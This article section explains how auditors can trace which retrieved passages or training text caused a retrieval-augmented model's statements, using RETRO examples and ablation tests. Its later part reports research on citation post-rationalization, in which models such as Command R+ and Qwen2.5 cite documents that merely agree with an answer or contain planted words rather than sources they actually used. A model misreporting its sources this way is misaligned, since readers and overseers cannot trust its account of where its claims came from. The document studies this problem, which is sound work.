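| Words | Where they appear | Subject of the passages | Support for the article's statement |
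|---|---|---|---|
| *Publishers Weekly* | both passages | how critics received two other books | none |
| Tyrone | one passage | the 2018 football final | none |
| 25 August to 6 September 2020 | both passages | the Tokyo Paralympics | full in one, partial in the other |

According to the article on *Great Circle*, *Publishers Weekly* gave the novel a starred review. In one of the retrieved passages, the magazine praises a different novelist, and in the other it gives a nonfiction book a mixed review. An auditor who followed the colours to these passages would find the magazine's name but nothing about *Great Circle*. The passages probably made RETRO more likely to write that name, so a passage can influence the choice of a word without being evidence for the sentence that contains it.

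For the football final, both passages come from versions of the same article about 2018, but they contain different parts of it. One mentions that Tyrone qualified despite an earlier defeat. The other has details of the television coverage instead and doesn't include the team's name. If retrieval supplied "Tyrone" directly, the name must have come from the passage that mentions the team.

The Paralympics dates are the best example of a retrieved fact, but they are harder to trace because both neighbours contain them. Only one neighbour was written before the Games were postponed, although Borgeaud and colleagues remark that both were. It presents the 2020 dates as the current plan, while the other reports the postponement and gives the old and new dates. Only the later passage supports the wording in Wikipedia's sentence, that the Games were *originally* scheduled for 2020. The overlap colours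 mark the dates in both passages, so they can't show which one RETRO relied on.

### Tracing text that RETRO wrote itself

The paper shows text that RETRO generated, marked with the overlap colours, next to a version generated with retrieval off. The colours can miss a possible source, as in the sample about beavers, where RETRO writes that they "use their flat tails to steer when they are swimming". Neither of the passages supplied directly to the model at that point mentions steering. A passage from the previous search compares beavers' tails to rudders, but the colours don't show this match because each chunk is compared only with the most recent passages. The earlier passage may have influenced the sentence through self-attention, or the fact may have come from RETRO's weights.

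The same chunk includes the statement that beavers gnaw at rocks. One of the current passages describes beavers picking up rocks and gnawing at trees, and RETRO seems to have combined the two into a claim found in none of the passages. A little earlier, RETRO's output uses "beaver dams" for the animals' houses, although the word in a passage it had just retrieved is "lodges".

The *Hamlet* sample, which RETRO got right only with retrieval, is easier to trace because it copies dozens of consecutive words. One retrieved passage switches partway through from *Hamlet* to the prologue of *Romeo and Juliet*, evidently because the two plays were next to each other in a file. The other passage stays with *Hamlet*, and RETRO follows it but leaves out a stray footnote number in the middle of a line.

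Two further samples show the same contrast. When RETRO continues the digits of pi without retrieval, it goes wrong after two digits, but with retrieval it copies a long series correctly. Given the opening of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man, RETRO with retrieval reproduces the next articles. Without retrieval, it writes a plausible imitation in which Article 3 calls property an inviolable and sacred right. That phrase actually comes from Article 17, so the weights had stored the wording without its correct position.

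Long exact copies like these are strong evidence that retrieval caused the output. The beaver comparison is weaker evidence, because the paper shows only one text with retrieval and one without, and two samples from the same model can also differ by chance.

### Why a match is not a cause

A retrieved passage may contain a fact that RETRO would have written without it. If the search returns a page about the Space Needle and RETRO writes "Seattle", the log and the overlap colours both suggest that the page was the source, even if the weights alone would have given "Seattle" a probability of 0.95. In this case, the difference in loss between RETRO and RETRO[OFF] will be close to zero. But that difference can't show which passage influenced the output, because RETRO[OFF] runs without any retrieved passages, including those for earlier chunks that still influence the current one.

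A passage may be the source of a statement even if the two don't match, because RETRO may have used something the passage only implies, such as a person's age.

Researchers disagree about how much you can learn about a statement's source by checking which passage received the most attention inside the network. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that one can often change a model's attention shares drastically without changing its prediction, so the shares can't be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that attention can still be useful as an explanation, because a prediction may have more than one valid explanation.

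### Testing for the cause

A more direct method is to change what RETRO can read and see whether the probability of the word changes. The auditor can remove a passage, alter it, or switch retrieval off. Suppose RETRO has named Adair as the chief executive of the fictional Harlow Mills after retrieving passages A and B. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each column describes a different possible situation.

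| What RETRO reads | Only A names Adair | A and B both name Adair | A, B and the weights all hold the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| B alone | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| A alone | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Neither (retrieval off) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| A and B, with "Adair" changed to "Boyle" | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

When only A names Adair, removing A lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.08, and removing B hardly matters. A is the source.

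When both passages name Adair, removing either one changes the probability by just 0.02, but removing both drops it to 0.05. An auditor who tested the passages one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The same could easily happen with the Paralympics dates.

When the weights also hold the name, removing both passages changes almost nothing, so RETRO didn't need them. But changing the name in the passages lowers the probability of "Adair" to 0.30, which means that RETRO was using them and would often have repeated whatever name they contained. The removal test is useful to an operator who plans to delete passages, and the alteration test to one who plans to correct them.

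Game theory offers a way to divide the credit between two passages, called the Shapley value. It averages what a passage adds when it comes first and what it adds when the other is already there:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(A) - p(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(A,B) - p(B)\big]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the probability when RETRO reads only A, and $p(\varnothing)$ is the probability when it reads neither A nor B. In the middle column, A's share is half of 0.85 plus half of 0.02, or 0.435. B's share is the same, and the two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.92. In the column where only A names Adair, A's share is 0.825 and B's is 0.025.

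This calculation needs a run for every combination of passages. Two passages take four runs, but a word near the end of a 2,048-token sequence can depend on 62 passages, which would take more than four quintillion. A practical auditor would group passages that contain the same fact and remove each group as a whole, because successive searches can return the same passage, as in the beaver example.

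Some details affect whether the test is fair:

- **Keep the text fixed.** The program should score the words RETRO has already written instead of generating them again. One different word would change the next query, and with it the passages for the rest of the text. With the text fixed, RETRO's design helps, because the encoder's output for each passage doesn't depend on the other passages.
- **Remove the passage from the search results and leave the database alone.** If the auditor deletes it from the database, the search returns the next closest entry, which may contain the same fact. That is a test of deletion, like the audit by Raeesi and Roed, and it answers a different question.
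- **Keep altered passages the same length.** RETRO's cross-attention takes account of position, so a longer name would shift everything after it.
- **Try an unrelated passage in the empty place.** When one passage disappears, the other gets all the attention, and that alone could change the prediction.

Borgeaud and colleagues point out that a user can modify the neighbours, the passages RETRO retrieves from its database. They measured how average scores changed with the number of neighbours and the size of the database, but for individual words and samples they only compared results with and without retrieval. Testing how a change to the neighbours affects a statement requires access to the model and its search results, and DeepMind released neither.

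### Citations that a model writes

Systems that put retrieved text in the prompt often ask the model to cite its sources, but the model can misreport them in a way that is hard to notice. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced it. A model that knows from its weights that Berlin is the capital of Germany could write the answer and then cite any document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and a reader can't detect it by checking the document, because the document does support the answer.

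Most automatic checks test whether a source supports a statement. *VeriCite* (2025), for example, describes a system that checks whether the cited passages logically imply each statement. Such checks can help catch unsupported claims, but they can't distinguish a source the model used from one that merely agrees with the statement.

Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material, the citation should not change unless the answer does. They tested the second condition on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They took a few words from a statement the model had made, pasted them into a different document and asked the question again. The model cited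 the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) later ran a similar test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found much lower rates. In one example, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, though the article about Ledger was still in its prompt.

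This happened with 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and with 2.9% on a set based on web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as about one in seven, which fits two of the three sets. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring rules, so it is unclear why their rates differ so much.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the earlier test lacked: they measured how often the model cites the same document with no words planted in it. For relevant but uncited documents, this rate is zero by design. The control matters more for documents the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited all of these somewhere in its answer without any planting, and 79% to 90% of the time after planting, so planting did not increase how often it cited them.

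The remaining cases are harder to interpret. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, that passage contains part of the answer, and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could count as following instructions, and they did not check the cases by hand. The test also records only which passage the model cites, so in the Ledger example, the model may have taken the answer from the right article both times and attached the wrong citation number to it.

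Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to fix its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards based mainly on the final answer. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The study could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training.

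van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a document that contained the answer or an irrelevant one. They then copied internal states from one run into the other to see which ones made the model start a citation. The state at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, although the question was identical in both runs. It appears to carry a signal that the same name also occurs in the document. The state at the answer itself mattered less than they had expected.

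They conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names and may be partly separate from the process that produces the answer. In another experiment that supports this, they amplified the components involved in citing, and the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, with almost no effect on its answers. But the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to distinguish them from the relevant ones. A document about Uganda that leaves out its capital would be a harder test of whether the model checks the content.

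The search program logs the passages it gives RETRO, which doesn't write citations itself. The log therefore can't include a passage that the model never received. But it is less specific than citations would be, because it lists two passages for every 64 tokens whether or not they had anything to do with the text.

### Matching text to the training data

A log of retrieved passages doesn't show the source of statements that come from the weights. Tracing those requires searching the training text. OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, finds runs of words in an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models that also appear in the model's training data, and shows the matching documents within seconds. The institute can offer this because it publishes its training data.

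OLMoTrace matches a model's output to its training text, much as the overlap colours match RETRO's output to its retrieved neighbours. In both cases, a match doesn't prove that the model used that text. The model may have learned the fact from many other documents with different wording. Removing a document from the training data and retraining would settle whether it mattered, but doing that for each statement is far too expensive. With RETRO, testing a retrieved passage takes only one extra run without it. An auditor of RETRO would ideally be able to search the training text as well, since a statement that doesn't depend on any retrieved passage probably comes from the weights.

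### Entries with a source attached

Co-LMLM, a model by Feldman and colleagues that looks up short pieces of text as it writes, makes tracing simpler. Each database entry is linked to its source document, and the retrieved words stay visible in the text between two markers. When asked who wrote *Smoke*, the model retrieves "Lisa Unger" and then writes "Lisa Unger" itself. An auditor can see the lookup, the words it returned and their source document without searching 128-token passages for a match.

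The link is most useful if the model relies on what it retrieves. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of the model's answers to questions about rarely viewed subjects, and 45 of the answers were wrong. In 32 of the 45, the model looked something up but did not retrieve the answer. In 12 it never looked up the relevant fact, and in only one did it retrieve the right answer and fail to use it. These results and the large drop in scores when the database is off suggest that the retrieved words usually determine the answer.

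The model can still state a fact without looking it up, which leaves no link to a source. A retrieved name may also come from the wrong context. For example, "Lisa Unger" could come from a document about any of Unger's books, so an auditor has to open the document to see whether it mentions *Smoke*. Feldman and colleagues don't report testing how often the linked document supports the statement.

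### Traceable errors

When asked who wrote *Rage*, Co-LMLM retrieved "Bob Woodward" and gave that answer. Woodward wrote a book called *Rage*, but the benchmark's expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman, who wrote a different one. At least five books have that title. The answer has a clear source, which may be entirely accurate, and the error is in matching the question to that entry.

In other cases the source is wrong or out of date. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can come with a correct citation if the cited document contains false information. The web pages in RETRO's database include old reports, jokes and mistakes. The passage that still described the Paralympics as planned for August 2020 was accurate when it was written. If RETRO had used it to state that the Games would take place that month, an auditor could easily have traced the false statement to its source.

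Two passages that make the same claim only weakly confirm it, because they may be copies of each other, like the two neighbours for the opening of *Great Circle*. An auditor checking whether a claim is true needs a source that doesn't derive from the same text, and RETRO's search is poorly suited to finding one because it favours close matches.
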